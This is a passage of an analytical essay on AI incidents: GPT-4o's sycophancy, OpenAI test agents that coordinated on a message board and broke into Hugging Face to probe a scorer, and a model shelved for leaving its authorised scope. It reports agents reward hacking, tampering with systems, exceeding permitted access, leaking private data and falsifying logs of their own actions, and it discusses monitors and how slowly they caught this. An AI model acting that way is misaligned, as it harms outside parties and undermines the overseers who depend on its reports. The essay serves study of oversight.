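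In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its earlier post-mortem, OpenAI blames the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, but people can also stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that agrees with them.

### Agents trying to pass a test

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of AI agents. To pass, an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but many found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports about 1,200 agents on the main message board. Around 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging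 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The instructions said that only the specified weakness counted, but training had taught the models something looser. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another agent had to make a social media post carry a particular time. It found no way to set the time, so it tampered with the system and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during training that contributed to the research model. The scoring rewarded the result without detecting how the agent got it, though nobody had made cheating part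 of the objective.

OpenAI's first account, on July 21, said that the agents entered Hugging Face to get solutions to the test. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* traces how that account changed. By the time of the break-in, the agents had long known how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

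METR bases this partly on the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions and 21 in helping other agents, and many showed more than one motive. AI agents classified the motives, and METR didn't have time to check the results closely, so the gap between 97 and 89 means little by itself. The stronger evidence is that agents with the right flag kept going.

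OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version of the scorer never made the check the agents expected. The agents could have passed by submitting the flag once they had it, so nothing they did afterwards raised their score.

This case comes closer than GPT-4o's flattery to showing that a trained model has an aim. If the agents had only wanted the flag, they would have stopped when they had it. The aim of getting a passing mark from the scorer predicts that they would continue, even in a situation nobody had prepared them for, and a substantive implicit objective has to make this kind of prediction. Their behaviour also depended on what they believed about the scorer. A learned habit of cheating wouldn't obviously change with such beliefs, and an agent following instructions would have given up flags it had obtained in a forbidden way.

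Some of the reasoning looks like an expected utility calculation. One agent cancelled an experiment it had prepared on the scorer after putting the chance that it would help at under 5% and the risk to its own result at perhaps more than 20%. Another believed it had already disqualified itself, and other agents urged it to end its run early so that they could learn from the outcome. It agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But ending its run couldn't improve its mark, so passing its own test can't have been its only aim.

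Critics can also find support here. Agents picked up goals from one another, and some lost sight of their tasks and collected access and passwords for the group. They got in one another's way. A few refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. Behaviour also depended heavily on context. OpenAI later measured how often its models attack systems outside the task during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, which leave the trained model unchanged. Even that reduction may not be enough when thousands of agents run at once, because the main message board began with a single agent's request for help.

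Breaking into another company to pass a test is an extreme solution by any ordinary standard, and the goal was bounded, since each task was either passed or failed. The cauldron's AI built spare machines to make near-certain success slightly more certain. These agents thought they would otherwise fail, so they expected a much larger gain. The incident therefore doesn't show that AI systems go to such lengths for a tiny gain.

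Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The more reasoning an agent could do, the more likely it was to join. An honest report that a task was impossible would have earned no marks, so the objective left out something its designers would have valued.

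### Ten weeks to notice

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The dates below come from the companies' accounts and METR's.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
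| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5–6 | After an outage, OpenAI opens an investigation and then replaces the affected service with a fresh copy, which wipes the messages |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents |
| July 16 | Hugging Face makes the attack public |
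| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had paused |

The leaders who handled the July 5 problem didn't know what the other team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. In early July, the company closed one route, cleared the board, and resumed the tests, but the agents had a new board within about a day. Like Arbital's 50-kilogram limit, the repair didn't remove whatever had made the unwanted plan attractive.

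OpenAI later locked away the research model without trying to correct it. For future models, it is expanding the use of graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded, and that reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. These changes add the missing parts to the objective. According to OpenAI, the large run resumed under new safety and security requirements on August 28, more than five weeks after the discovery.

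### A model held back before release

OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, crediting changes that range from the data in early training to the grading in reinforcement learning. It also says that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

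This is the critics' strongest case, because the developer found the fault itself and acted before it reached customers. But the fault was in the same quality that OpenAI said it had improved, which suggests that a correction to one model may not carry over to the next. The company may also have become stricter. The reported reason, leaving the authorised scope, can mean anything from editing one file too many to attacking another company, so it doesn't establish whether the behaviour was extreme.

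Shelving a release leaves the model's objective unchanged, though it gives the developer time to revise it. It also protects only the people who would have used the model. For example, OpenAI never released the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test.

### Whether correction came in time

In all three cases the developer kept control of the model. OpenAI restored an old version, locked a model away and cancelled a release. No agent seems to have fought to keep its objective, and some ended their own runs early, which an agent trying to survive wouldn't do. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title as the METR report that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This counts against the scenario in which an AI behaves well until its programmers can't interfere.

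But the agents did try to deceive the scorer. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the examples it found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI had supplied the transcripts that contained the false entries. A record falsified to fool a scorer will also mislead human investigators who want to correct the agent, even if the agent didn't intend to mislead them.

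Developers also need to see the behaviour soon enough. Flattery appears in every conversation, yet it took users to bring it to light. OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI has improved its detection of this kind of behaviour with hindsight. It now tells staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On July 11, the share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. A 30-minute rule could have interrupted that, but OpenAI's response on July 19 came too late.

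Some of the harm was irreversible. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords, but agents had copied private data into a public dataset, and nobody can be sure who saw it. The formal case for revision assumes reversible losses and an optimiser that moves slowly between reviews. GPT-4o roughly met those conditions, but the July agents did not. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one.

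Proponents therefore have the stronger argument about timing, since correction came after the behaviour in both cases that did harm. Critics are right that correction eventually worked, though the systems weren't resisting it.

Three cases can't show how often revision succeeds. They all come from one company, and people know about them because somebody noticed the problem. A faulty objective that nobody noticed would leave no post-mortem, and an update that went well would rarely get one. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst.

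Even METR's outside investigation of the July attack was limited almost exclusively to July 7 to 13. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where the report notes it. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. It found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the claim that rewards for cheating helped to produce it rests on OpenAI's word.
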